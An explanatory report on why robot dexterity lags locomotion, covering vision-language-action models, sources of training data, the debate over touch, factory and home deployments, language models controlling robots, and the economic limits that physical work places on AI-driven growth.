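Robots have improved much faster at moving about than at handling objects. A walking robot touches the ground in only a few places, usually the soles of its feet, and its makers know the weight and shape of every part of its body. A simulator can therefore predict a step or a backflip quite accurately, so the robot can practise for thousands of hours in simulation.

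A robot handling objects touches things whose weight, softness and surface it does not know. The points of contact keep changing, and friction depends on roughness too fine to see. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, writes that an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. Goldberg (2025) argues in *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* that robots that learn to handle objects in simulation often fail with real ones for this reason. Acrobatics came first partly because a fall is easy to detect in a simulator, but also because the simulated physics of acrobatics is much closer to reality.

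Even acrobatic robots may cope badly with surprises. Jim Fan, who directs robotics research at Nvidia, calls this the "blind gymnast" problem, according to a late-2026 article in Hindustan Times. The robot performs a routine it has practised in simulation and falls over when it meets an unexpected kerb. Speakers at a conference in December 2025 said that many humanoid robots still struggled with stairs and with picking up a glass of water (Fortune, 2025). In July 2026, People's Daily described walking and navigation as maturing, and grasping, turning and assembling objects as the harder problem.

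### How does a vision-language-action model work?

Much of the recent progress in handling has come from vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. Google DeepMind introduced the term in 2023 with its RT-2 model and used the same approach for its 2025 Gemini Robotics models. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail how Physical Intelligence builds one.

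They started from Gemma 3, a Google model with about 4 billion parameters that had already learned from the web what a towel looks like and what "fold" means. To this they added an "action expert", a smaller network of 860 million parameters that produces the movements. On most of their robots, the model repeats these steps two or three times a second:

1. It receives images from up to four cameras, including one on each wrist, along with the positions of the robot's joints and an instruction such as "fold the shirt".
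2. The action expert produces the next 50 movement commands, enough for one second.
3. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 of them, and the model starts again with new images.

For longer jobs, another model breaks the instruction into parts, such as "open the fridge door". A third model can generate a picture of how the scene should look a few seconds later, which gives the robot details that words leave out, such as how to hold the handle.

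To train the model, engineers show it recorded images and adjust its parameters to make the commands that came next in the recording more probable. If the model instead predicted the average movement, it would knock over a cup that half the demonstrators had reached around on the left and half on the right. The action expert avoids this by starting from random numbers and refining them, in five steps, into one plausible movement.

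The quality of the recordings matters too. Ai and colleagues label each one with its speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. The model can then learn from clumsy and failed attempts without imitating them, because the engineers always ask for quality 5 and no mistakes when the robot is working. A version trained without the labels did worse on laundry, espresso and cardboard boxes.

Physical Intelligence's model also folded shirts with a pair of long, heavy industrial arms, though its training data included no laundry done with those arms. It did about as well as expert human operators did on their first attempts with the arms. The model had already learned to fold shirts on other robots, so it was applying a known skill to a new body. For a less familiar job, putting a sweet potato in an air fryer, a person could talk a robot through each step. Google DeepMind reported in 2025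 that its Gemini Robotics 1.5 model also transferred skills between differently shaped robots. Both transfer results come from the companies' own tests.

### Where the training data come from

Language models learn from text that people had already written for other purposes. Few people had reason to record robots' joint movements before robot companies needed the data, so developers have to produce it in one of four ways.

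Teleoperation gives the best match. A person controls the robot from a distance, often by moving a second pair of arms that the robot copies, while a computer records the images and commands. But an operator who works for eight hours produces at most eight hours of data. Holson adds that the operator usually cannot feel the forces on the robot's hand and can do little with its fingers beyond opening and closing them. The robot therefore learns from recordings that lack much of the operator's skill.

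Robots can practice quickly and cheaply in simulation, but simulators' errors about contact and friction matter most in the skills where robots need the most practice. Simulation may still be useful for expanding a small set of real recordings. *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?*, an essay on scaling up robot data, describes an experiment in which Nvidia researchers and colleagues used 10 real demonstrations of a task to produce 1,000 simulated ones. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that simulated experience helps compare possible actions and predict risks but cannot replace measurements of what physically happens.

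Video of people is the most plentiful training data. Goldberg estimates that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, much of it showing people cooking, folding or stacking things. But video does not record how hard anyone pressed, and researchers cannot yet recover exact finger movements from flat images. Figure and Tesla, which both build humanoid robots, announced in 2025 that they would train them on first-person video. In December 2025 Physical Intelligence reported that its models became able to transfer skills from human video as they grew in scale.

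Data from new situations is worth more than data from repeated ones, as the start-up Asimov's prices show. Asimov sends cleaners wearing sensors to homes in San Francisco. Hindustan Times reports that the first three-hour visit is free and later ones start at $10 an hour.

Only a robot's own trials show what happens when that particular robot acts on real objects. But each trial takes time and wears the machine, and someone usually has to put everything back afterwards. A robot that never succeeds also learns little from its failures, so developers normally begin with demonstrations.

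### Learning from the robot's own trials

Imitation alone can at best match the demonstrator. To go further, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, used reinforcement learning, in which a system practises and learns from the outcome. The robot attempts a task while a person records whether it succeeded, and sometimes takes control to correct a mistake. A separate network then learns from all the recordings to predict how many steps remain until the task is done. Comparing its predictions before and after a short series of movements shows whether they helped:

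advantage = predicted steps before − steps taken − predicted steps after

Suppose the network predicts that the task will take 1,000 more steps. If the robot takes 50 steps and the estimate falls to 900, the advantage is 1,000 − 50 − 900 = 50, so those movements were better than expected. If the robot instead drops the shirt during those 50 steps and the estimate rises to 1,200, the advantage is −250. The engineers use the advantage to label movements as positive or negative, count all human corrections as positive and train the model again. When the robot is working, they ask the model only for positive movements.

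This more than doubled the number of successful attempts per hour at making espresso and folding varied laundry, and cut failures by about half. One robot made espresso for 13 hours straight. In a strict test that required the shirt's collar to face up, the robot succeeded 97% of the time after two rounds of 600 attempts each. In box assembly, the robot slowed down after the first round of practice and improved only after the second. Each round took 600 attempts by the robot alone and 360 with human help.

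The results suggest that practice can make a robot reliable at a task it can already partly do. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that people still had to judge the attempts, step in and reset the scene. Their method also trained a separate model for each task, but Physical Intelligence later used the practice data from these specialists to train π0.7, a general model that did about as well as the specialists without further training on any one task. In March 2026 the company reported a faster method that improved performance on precise tasks with only a few hours of data.

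In principle, robots in customers' homes and factories could keep learning in the same way. *Physical AI* notes that engineers can check each version of the model before releasing it, because they update it between rounds and not after every action.

### The 100,000-year data gap

Goldberg thinks the shortage of data will hold robots back for a long time. He estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images used to train large AI models. In August 2025, the largest robot dataset he knew of held about one year of data. At that rate, he wrote, a robot with as much training data as ChatGPT would be ready in 100,000 years.

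The size of the estimate is easy to check. Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Sawtell-Rickson (2026), in *The Scale of Robot Training*, assumes 1.3 tokens a word and a reading speed of 300 words a minute. At those rates, 100,000 years of reading without a break comes to

100,000 years × 526,000 minutes × 300 words × 1.3 tokens ≈ 20 trillion tokens.

That is a reasonable figure for a large model, since Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024. A set of 4 trillion tokens would give 20,000 years, the number Sawtell-Rickson reaches. The gap varies about fivefold with the choice of model but remains enormous.

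The forecast of 100,000 years is much weaker than the estimate of the gap, because companies can use more robots. *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* takes a smaller target of 2 trillion tokens and assumes that a robot collects 10 useful ones a second. At that rate, one robot working nonstop would need over 6,000 years. The essay then assumes that the robot collects useful data only a tenth of the time, and rounds up to 70,000 years. Dividing by 1,000 robots, by 10 for simulation and by 10 again for human video leaves 0.7 years. The essay puts the cost at about a billion dollars.

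A training centre that opened in Cixi, China, in May 2026 expects its 40 robots to produce a little over 90 hours of useful training a day, or about two and a quarter hours each. That is close to the tenth of the day that the essay assumed after allowing for idle time. At that rate, 10,000 robots would collect about 940 years of data a year and need more than a century to reach Goldberg's 100,000 years. With both tenfold savings, they would need about one year.

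The dispute therefore depends mostly on whether simulation and human video can replace real practice. The essay concedes that its two savings may not multiply if the hard part of robotics is the contact between gripper and object, which is where Goldberg says simulation and video fail.

The gap also depends on today's learning methods. Amin and colleagues trained their model on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. A five-year-old who is awake 12 hours a day has had about 22,000 hours of experience, including touch and constant trial and error. Children still learn to handle unfamiliar objects with far less than 100,000 years of data. Erdil argues that this is because they learn more efficiently, while Zador argues that they inherit much of the skill. A better learning method might close part of the gap without any new data.

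Goldberg recommends a slower route, in which engineers use conventional methods, such as explicit geometry and physics, to make a robot good enough to sell for one job, and collect data while it works. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, gathered 22 years of data in four years by sorting more than 100 million parcels, and used it to help its machines learn to stack parcels. He therefore has a commercial interest in this approach, and handling parcels is limited training for a robot that has to fold towels.

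### Can a robot learn dexterity without touch?

Brooks, whose company makes wheeled robots for warehouses, argues in his 2025 essay that collecting more video would not help much because video leaves out the touch information that hands depend on. He describes an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden, in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After an anaesthetic numbed her fingertips, she fumbled, failed to pick up a fallen match and took about four times as long. The human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, around 1,000 of them at the tip of each finger. Some respond to pressure and others to the faint vibration of an object starting to slip.

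Brooks's deeper argument is that machine learning succeeded at speech recognition, image labelling and language after people had already worked out how to capture each signal and present it in a useful form. These systems are often described as learning everything from raw data, but telephone engineers had learned which parts of a voice a listener needs, image-recognition networks imitate structures that biologists found in the brains of cats and monkeys, and writing is a way of recording language. Nobody has built comparable ways to record, store and replay touch. He also thinks robots are learning the wrong thing, since most learn to go directly from what they sense to the next movement, while people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it.

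A reader of the essay objected that a woman born without a sense of touch lives independently and has a job. Brooks replied that her movements are very unlike other people's, and that she could not do the manual jobs that humanoid companies promise to fill. Most people, for example, can reach into a bag pocket, recognise the objects inside without looking and pull out the right one. Another reader pointed out that sceptics had also expected language models to fail without any experience of the things words refer to. A third argued that losing a sense one has always relied on is weak evidence about a machine that learned without it.

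Results since the essay favour the objectors, at least for many household tasks. Holson had proposed a "Humanoid Olympics" of chores meant to be too hard for robots that rely on sight and simple grippers. *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) describes how Physical Intelligence trained its latest model on these chores. Holson told Scientific American that robots did nearly all of them within three months, and that he had "wildly underestimated" robots without touch. Physical Intelligence's robots had no force sensors. They may still have sensed contact indirectly, because the model receives the gripper's position, and fingers that stop before they close must have met something.

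Koetsier notes in *The Robot Olympics Will Have Zero Sports. Here’s Why* that the tests included some shortcuts, such as a wooden block in place of dog droppings. The model also had extra training for these challenges, so its results do not show that it could handle the objects in a stranger's kitchen. Brooks's strongest claim, that companies cannot teach robots any dexterity with sight alone, now looks too broad. His narrower point, that robots will need touch to match people across all manual work, remains plausible for jobs such as fitting a hidden pipe or finding a coin in a bag.

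Better sensors and hands could remove part of the problem. A group led by Pulkit Agrawal at MIT has built a device that attaches a robot hand alongside the wearer's own. The wearer moves both hands together and feels some of the force on the robot's joints, while touch sensors on the robot's fingers and palm record the contact. According to Hindustan Times, the best robot hands now match or surpass human hands in dexterity, but Ludovic Righetti, a roboticist at New York University, says they are less sensitive than human hands, which can find a single grain of sand by touch.

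Adding touch would make the data gap worse at first. Existing videos contain no touch data, and most teleoperation recordings contain little or none, so developers would have to collect most of it from scratch. Differences between sensors would also make it harder to combine recordings from different hands.

### What better software cannot fix

A robot with perfect software would still run out of power. If it draws 500 watts, an eight-hour shift takes 4 kilowatt-hours, and a battery that stores 200 watt-hours per kilogram would weigh 20 kilograms. Carrying that battery takes more power, which calls for a bigger battery. Swapping smaller batteries during the shift reduces the weight the robot carries, but the employer then needs spare batteries and somewhere to charge them.

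Parts also wear out. Repeated bending breaks the wires in a robot's joints, so the New York company Reflex wants its wires to survive at least 20 million bends. A wire that bent once every three seconds, day and night, would reach that total in under two years. In factories, dust and reflections disrupt the cameras, and constant work heats the motors. Brooks says that nobody has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industry. The most common robot hand is still a design from the 1960s, two parallel jaws that open and close. All of the robots Ai and colleagues tested used parallel jaws.

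The strength that makes a robot useful also makes it dangerous to people nearby. Most walking humanoids stay upright by making quick, powerful corrections with their motors, and a falling robot can swing its metal legs hard into a bystander. Doubling a robot's height without changing its proportions makes it eight times as heavy and gives it twice as far to fall, so the energy of a fall rises about sixteenfold. Brooks advises people to stay three metres away from a full-sized walking robot. A commenter who appeared to speak for Agility Robotics, which makes the humanoid Digit, replied that factories can keep robots in separate areas for now. He expected a version that could safely work beside people in about 24 months. Wheels reduce the danger of falls, and Brooks expects many future "humanoids" to have them, but they are little use on stairs.

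Finally, a company can start another copy of a language model on any suitable computer in minutes, but every additional robot needs motors, metal, sensors and assembly. Robots are getting cheaper, though. The average price of humanoids from the Chinese manufacturer Unitree fell from 593,400 yuan in 2023 to 166,400 in 2025, partly because the company began selling smaller robots.

The skill itself is easy to copy. When one robot learns to fold a shirt, its maker can send the new software to every identical robot the same day. π0.7's success with unfamiliar arms suggests that some of the skill could also transfer to robots with different bodies. A breakthrough in dexterity could therefore spread quickly to existing robots, but after that its use could grow only as fast as factories built more.

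## How well do robots do real work today?

A video of a robot making a bed proves that the robot managed it once. A buyer also needs to know how often it fails, how long it takes and how much help people give it. Few companies publish all three. The best evidence by late 2026 covers homes, a car plant and a parts factory:

| Setting | Task | Result | Pace | Human help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 unfamiliar homes in California | Tidy toys, fold towels or make a bed | 56% of attempts | Limits of 1 minute a toy and 3 minutes a towel | None allowed |
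| BMW car plant in South Carolina | Place sheet-metal parts for welding | 90,000 parts in 1,250 hours | About 50 seconds a part, with no human comparison | People dealt with exceptions |
| Bearing factory in China | Load metal parts into machines | Over 98% of parts | 35–40 seconds a part, against 15 for a skilled worker | Not reported |

The robot maker supplied the first set of figures and BMW the second. The third probably also comes from the companies involved.

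### Unfamiliar homes

In September 2026, the humanoid robot maker Figure published its home test of a model called Helix 2.5. The robot had to put 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket, fold towels so that the corners nearly met, or make a bed. According to Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026), the company fixed the grading rules in advance and used one unchanged version of the model for each task in all 30 homes. The toys, towels and bedding were new to the robot. An attempt counted as a failure if the robot finished only part of the task or a person had to step in for safety.

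A robot can fail such a test by mishandling a single object. If tidying went about as well as the other chores, a 56% success rate with 14 toys means the robot handled roughly 96% of the toys correctly, since 0.96^14 is about 0.56. The time limit also gave it a quarter of an hour for 15 toys, and most people are several times faster.

Figure also trained an identical network on the same recordings of the three chores without first training it on Index, the company's collection of videos of people doing everyday things. That network succeeded 9% of the time. Levi's *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении* reports that the full model succeeded in 237 of 420 attempts, and that more than 86,000 people a week contribute to Index through a phone app and wearable cameras.

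Figure's *Introducing Index* reports uploads of 30 minutes of video a second, or nearly five years of footage a day. At that rate, collecting 100,000 years of video, the size of Goldberg's data gap, would take about 55 years. Figure says it is on a path to a hundredfold increase, which would cut the time to about seven months. Video doesn't record touch, but the jump from 9% to 56% is good evidence that it can replace some of a robot's own practice.

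In another experiment, Figure trained four models on increasing amounts of Index, with the largest amount eight times the smallest. The models' errors in predicting movements fell so regularly that Figure could forecast the error of the model trained on the most data from the errors of the other three. Figure did not measure completed chores, so the experiment does not show how much video a robot would need to succeed 99% of the time.

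Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* points out that nobody has independently reviewed the results and that the robot is not on sale. Figure's films look more impressive. In *Helix-02 Bedroom Tidy*, two robots tidy a bedroom in under two minutes, hanging up clothes, taking out the rubbish and making the bed together. But they ran the previous model. Infobae reports that it depended on recordings from the places where it would later work.

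Home robots that people can order rely on human help. 1X advertises its NEO humanoid for $20,000, or $499 a month, with US deliveries starting in 2026. NEO will arrive with basic autonomy, and owners can book a remote expert to supervise unfamiliar or complicated tasks, according to Market Business News. Tau Robotics, a San Francisco start-up, charges $60 an hour for a humanoid to clean a customer's home, Hindustan Times reports. Customers may not care whether a person is steering the robot, but a remote operator's wages are part of the cost.

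### Factories

At BMW's plant in Spartanburg, Figure's previous robot, Figure 02, spent about ten months of 2025 picking up sheet-metal parts and positioning them for welding. It contributed to more than 30,000 cars and operated for 1,250 hours, or about 29 hours a week, which is less than one full-time job. BMW added safety barriers and partitions and improved the factory's 5G coverage for the pilot.

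According to the Czech site volny.centrum.cz, carmakers almost never publish direct comparisons between humanoids and people, so the pilot mainly shows the robot's endurance. The robot did one job in a space prepared for it, while people nearby switched between jobs and handled anything unusual. Sacra's *figure ai*, a profile for investors, reports that failures in the forearm and wrist electronics shaped the design of the next model, and that 40 of the newer robots have since started work at the plant. BMW's published account of the pilot does not cover that later deployment, so the deployment needs confirmation.

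The Chinese wheel-bearing maker ZhaoFeng Mechanical uses 15 Kuavo humanoid robots from Leju Robotics at 15 workstations, where they handle more than ten types of part. According to City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In*, the robots could not hold the parts steadily when they arrived and needed about 15,000 practice grasps. Engineers also had to keep collecting training data on the line because of oil stains, changing light and people walking past.

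A 98% success rate is not very high for repetitive work. At 35 to 40 seconds a part, a robot handles about 96 parts an hour and fails on about two of them. Fifteen robots running continuously would fail about 29 times an hour, or once every two minutes. City News Service does not report who deals with these failures, but somebody has to retrieve the part or restart the robot. If each failure took one minute to fix, the fifteen robots would take up half of one worker's time. If it took four minutes, they would need two workers.

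The robots would save less labour than their number suggests, because they are slow. A skilled worker who takes 15 seconds a part loads 240 an hour, so fifteen robots would do the work of about six people, minus time lost to failures. In practice, the robots produced only about 60,000 parts over the first year, which one skilled worker could load in 250 hours, or a little over six weeks.

Leju and ZhaoFeng are trying to cut the humanoid's time to 15 seconds, but a fixed robotic arm can already do the job in ten. ZhaoFeng is interested in humanoids because smaller manufacturers often switch products, and a fixed arm cannot adapt on its own when the tools change, so people still load many machines by hand. Slow robots can also be useful outside working hours, and ZhaoFeng is exploring whether they could position parts before a shift starts, which might add two or three hours of production a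 day. City News Service does not expect humanoids to do car wiring, welding, painting or polishing for at least eight years.

Some robots without a human shape already do much finer work. At a Shanghai industrial fair in September 2026, Flexiv Robotics showed arms that use cameras and force sensors to plug memory cards into running servers, and the company has already installed the system in a Shanghai factory, according to City News Service's *Robots, No Longer Just Dancing Gimmicks, Penetrate Factory Floors*. These are sellers' demonstrations, but they suggest that machines can master a precise movement when engineers choose the object and workplace in advance. Handling unexpected objects and conditions is harder.

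### How many humanoids have jobs?

Humanoid robot shipments are growing very fast from a low base. The market research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000 shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, up 432% from a year earlier, which implies about 4,700 in the first half of 2025. City News Service puts shipments in China alone at about 18,000 for all of 2025 and expects 62,500 in 2026.

Nobody seems to have published a count of how many humanoids do paid work. The closest figure is an estimate by Counterpoint, another research firm, that more than 60% of shipments in the first half of 2026 were for entertainment, data collection or research. If that share applies to IDC's total, fewer than 10,000 went to all other uses, including factory trials. Hindustan Times describes performing as effectively the only job humanoids do at a significant scale.

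The world has about five million conventional industrial robots, and factories install more than 600,000 a year, according to the International Federation of Robotics. They mostly repeat fixed movements at fixed stations. Humanoids are a small addition to this industry, aimed at jobs that were too varied or too expensive to automate with ordinary robot arms.

The planned rollouts are small too. The warehouse operator GXO and the robot maker Apptronik hope to deploy up to 1,000 Apollo humanoids over four years, starting in North America in late 2027. Trials begin that year, and the rollout depends on meeting agreed targets for productivity and safety, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026). Renault plans to have ten humanoids at work by the end of 2026 and 350 a year later, though it says that human dexterity and quick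 decisions remain irreplaceable. Shanghai's government wants 8,000 on the city's production lines by 2028. Together these plans total fewer than 10,000 humanoids, about one for every 500 conventional industrial robots.

### Cheaper robots

Falling prices make larger plans conceivable. Righetti's laboratory at New York University paid about $1 million for one of its first humanoids in the mid-2000s, and Hindustan Times reports that an equivalent Chinese machine now costs around $50,000. IDC valued the robots shipped in early 2026 at $740 million, or about $30,000 each, though that average includes both small entertainment robots and full-sized industrial ones. A complete factory system costs much more, at 2.2 to 4.9 million Czech crowns (very roughly $100,000 to $230,000), according to a study by the consultancy NEXERY cited by volny.centrum.cz.

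A slow robot can be expensive to use even if its price is low. Suppose a $50,000 humanoid works 2,000 hours a year and lasts three years. Its purchase price comes to about $8.30 per hour of operation. If it takes two and a half times as long as a person, as at ZhaoFeng, doing an hour of a person's work costs about $21, before electricity, repairs and the wages of whoever deals with failures. Matching a person's speed would save as much as cutting the robot's price by 60%. Running it two shifts a day would halve the purchase cost per hour if it still lasted three years.

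No company has publicly shown that humanoids pay for themselves on a production line. NEXERY expects systems to fall in price to about 1.3 million crowns by the end of the decade and to pay for themselves within a year in labour-intensive plants. That forecast depends on motors, sensors, computers and batteries getting cheaper. McKinsey estimates that these parts make up 85% to 90% of a robot's cost.

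### Can a language model steer a robot?

Earlier language models could plan, for example by working out that cleaning up a spill starts with finding a rag, but they needed other software to move the arm. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (July 2026) gave several language models that had not been trained to control robots direct control of an arm, a humanoid and a four-legged robot, and the models did poorly. On LIBERO, a standard set of tasks for a robot arm, the best general model succeeded 5.5% of the time, according to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*. MolmoAct, a vision-language-action model, scored 86%.

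OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two months later. Thijs Simonian, who works on robotics at OpenAI, connected it to a cheap arm and some paintbrushes and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a picture. The fifth version was strikingly good. Astra uses camera images to decide where the gripper should go next, and ordinary software works out the joint angles. Astra then checks the result and adjusts.

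Robocurve, an independent evaluator of robots, tested models on putting a block into a bowl. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 succeeded 5% of the time and Astra 95% (19 of 20 attempts). Huxiu's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) reports that Astra succeeded in only 2 of 20 attempts at a more precise task, fitting a round puzzle piece into its slot.

Nvidia researchers ran a larger test on 120 simulated handling tasks. Astra succeeded on 74.8% of attempts when it worked as an agent in OpenAI's coding tool, and on 66.3% when it controlled the robot directly, according to unwire.hk's *OpenAI 解散機械人團隊 GPT-6 Astra 模擬成功率 74.8% 勝專用模型 51%* (2026). The best specialised model on the test's leaderboard scored 51.0%, but Nvidia did not run it alongside Astra. The two specialised models Nvidia did run scored 36.8% and 28.0%.

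Astra was accurate but slow and expensive. Each success as an agent cost about $36 in computing. Direct control cost about $2 per success but took nearly 19 seconds per decision, while specialised models respond in milliseconds. Slowness matters less in simulation, which engineers can pause. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), from the robot company Galbot, describes a 30-second walking run that took 250 calls to Astra, averaging 40 seconds each. A real robot would have fallen over during the first call, but the simulation was paused while Astra responded, for nearly three hours in total.

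Much of this delay comes from how engineers connect the model to the robot. Robocurve asked Astra to stand three bottles upright with real arms, then gave the same model new tools that could change the arms' speed and send several commands at once. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that successes rose from 5 in 10 to 10 in 10. The median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4, which is still very slow for this task, and the computing cost per attempt fell from $164 to $13.

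*Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) describes a similar test by Toloka, a company that sells AI training data, on a two-armed robot. Astra chose and picked up the right object 90% of the time when it controlled the movements from camera images, against 30% for conventional control software. When it could only choose from a list of ready-made movements described in words, it succeeded 25% of the time on an easier version of the test. So its success depended on judging where things were and adjusting as it went, as well as on knowing which object to pick.

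### What independent tests add

Yang (2026), a researcher at Nvidia, explains in The Robot Report that most independent testing happens in simulation because tests on real robots are expensive, slow and hard to repeat. Real tests can also include few trials. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* (itcanthink) reports that some teams often failed to finish the comparisons they had agreed to do on RoboArena, a leaderboard where volunteers compare pairs of models. *RoboDojo* (2026) is designed to combine both approaches, with 42 simulated tasks and 18 real ones. Astra briefly led its ranking, ahead of specialised models from Physical Intelligence and others.

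In November the company Artificial Analysis tested nine language models on a simulated Unitree humanoid with three-fingered hands. Each model wrote code to direct the robot, while separate software kept it balanced. Each model had five practice runs at each of ten tasks. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, completed 61 of its 100 scored attempts. With partial credit, it scored 71, compared with 46 for the original GPT-6 Astra, released less than three months earlier.

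Almost all the failures involved the robot's hands. Every model got full marks for steering the robot around packages in a warehouse. None put any laundry into a washing machine, and the nine models together racked five dishes in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher. When a model moved a box onto a shelf, the robot squeezed the box between its palms without closing its fingers. In a separate trial with a fragile dish, seven of the nine models broke it at least once, although the testers had warned them.

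These results count against part of the forecast that dexterity comes last. A general model became fairly skilled at perceiving and moving objects without robot data, which few roboticists expected of a chatbot a year ago. That much skill therefore did not require hundreds of millions of years of evolution or 100,000 years of recorded practice. The model mostly learned to identify and locate objects and move the gripper to the right place. Grasping awkward objects and fitting parts together, where contact forces matter most, remain hard, and nobody knows whether the next few models will learn them in the same way.

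OpenAI broke up its separate robotics team and moved the researchers into its main research group because it found that general models could be applied directly to robots. Guanya Shi, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, told reporters he took this to mean that OpenAI no longer regards robots as a special problem. But he thinks robots will still need small onboard models because they cannot stop working whenever their connection drops. Russ Tedrake of MIT, who also runs a robotics company, argues that robot makers have an advantage AI laboratories may lack, because their machines are already gathering experience at real workplaces.

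A large, slow model could still speed up robotics without controlling robots as they work. Huxiu reports that the researcher Lingxiao Guo gave Astra camera footage and movement data from a real robot, and Astra built a simulation of the scene. Engineers could reportedly use it to replay the movements and test contact with the objects. If such simulations are accurate enough, engineers could use them to train the small, fast models that run on robots.

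## How much can the remaining human tasks hold back output?

By late 2026 AI could do much of the work people do at a screen, while most humanoid robots were still limited to demonstrations or trials. Suppose that gap widened until remote work cost almost nothing and physical work still needed people. Output would still be limited, because a customer who gets an architect's drawings for free still has to pay someone to build the house. The economic gain would depend on how well cheap remote work could substitute for scarce physical work.

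The economist William Baumol used string quartets to illustrate the underlying pattern in the 1960s. Four musicians need as long to play a Beethoven quartet as they did two centuries ago, while factory workers make many times more per hour. Concert halls have to pay musicians enough to keep them from taking other jobs, so tickets become more expensive relative to manufactured goods. Baumol's cost disease is this tendency for the sectors that improve least to take a growing share of spending. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* gives healthcare, education and housing as examples of essential sectors that are hard to automate. Agriculture's share of output fell as food got cheaper, because people do not eat ten times as much when food is cheap. It accounted for most of output in many pre-industrial societies and now accounts for 1% to 2% in the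 United States.

Cheaper production can shrink a sector's share of the economy or increase it. Epoch AI contrasts agriculture, whose share fell, with British textiles in the Industrial Revolution, whose share grew as machines made cloth cheaper. Remote work could follow either path.

### A formula for bottlenecks

Economists describe the difference with the elasticity of substitution, a number saying how easily one input replaces another in production. The usual formula is

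Y = [s·A^r + (1−s)·B^r]^(1/r)

where

- Y is total output,
- A is the amount of remote work and B the amount of physical work,
- s is the share of income that goes to remote work today, and
- r sets how easily one kind of work replaces the other. The elasticity is 1/(1−r).

Y, A and B all equal 1 at today's levels. An elasticity near 0 describes inputs used in fixed proportions, such as car bodies and engines. A very high elasticity describes inputs that are nearly interchangeable, such as two brands of petrol.

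The best-known estimate of s comes from the economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman. In 2020 they used survey data on nearly 1,000 occupations, such as whether people work outdoors every day, to judge which jobs people could do entirely from home. They estimated that these made up 37% of American jobs and paid 46% of all wages.

Now let AI make remote work unlimited while physical work stays the same. With an elasticity of 0.7, r is 1 − 1/0.7, or about −0.43. Because r is negative, A^r shrinks towards zero as A grows, and the formula becomes

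Y = 0.54^(1/r) = 0.54^(−2.33) ≈ 4.2

Output can therefore rise to at most about 4.2 times its present level. With an elasticity of 0.5, r is −1 and the limit is 1/0.54, or about 1.9. At exactly 1, the formula turns into Y = A^0.46 × B^0.54, which has no limit. The table shows how many times today's output the economy would produce:

| Elasticity | 10 times the remote work | 100 times | Unlimited |
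|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 0.7 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| 1 | 2.9 | 8.3 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.0 | 26 | No limit |

The formula also reproduces Baumol's disease. With an elasticity of 0.7 and a hundredfold increase in remote work, the share of income going to remote work falls from 46% to about 11%. With an elasticity of 2, it instead rises to about 89%, as happened on a smaller scale with textiles.

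### What the sum leaves out

The 46% is a share of wages, which are only part of GDP. Erdil puts labour's share of American GDP at around 60%, with most of the rest going to the owners of machines, buildings and land, so remote wages are about 28% of GDP. The limit at an elasticity of 0.7 would drop from 4.2 to about 2.1 if the other 72% stayed fixed, but capital would grow because a richer economy can build more machines.

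The calculation also assumes that displaced office workers stay idle. If half of them moved into physical jobs, the physical workforce would grow by about 29%, and the limit would rise in proportion, from 4.2 to 5.4. That assumes they would be as productive as the people already in those jobs. Such moves are also uncommon today. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) reports that in American data for 2010 to 2019, only 19% of unemployed people from management, professional, sales and office jobs who found work took it outside those fields.

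The formula also leaves out new goods. Nearly free remote work would let people make things that nobody sells today, such as a feature film for one viewer. On the other hand, the assumption of "unlimited" remote work is generous, because every extra AI worker needs chips, buildings and electricity.

The share of remote work is uncertain. Barnett, who wrote Epoch AI's analysis, had GPT-4o label the tasks of American occupations and classed 34% of them as remote. All five of the most important tasks were remote in only 13% of occupations. Dingel and Neiman's figure was 37% of jobs, and Barnett explains the gap by saying they asked what people could do from home in a pandemic, when standards had loosened. With a share of 34%, the limit at an elasticity of 0.7 is about 2.6.

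### How strong are the bottlenecks?

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, applied this reasoning to AI, which it treated as the latest form of automation. It concluded that the remaining human tasks could limit growth, but that growth could still explode if AI took over all production of both goods and ideas.

Charles Jones and his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti have since tried to estimate this restraint. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), they call essential tasks "weak links" because the scarcest one limits everything else. They set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3. Software is about 2% of American GDP, so under that assumption infinite productivity in all software tasks would raise GDP by less than 1%. Infinite productivity in all cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP,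 would raise it by less than a fifth.

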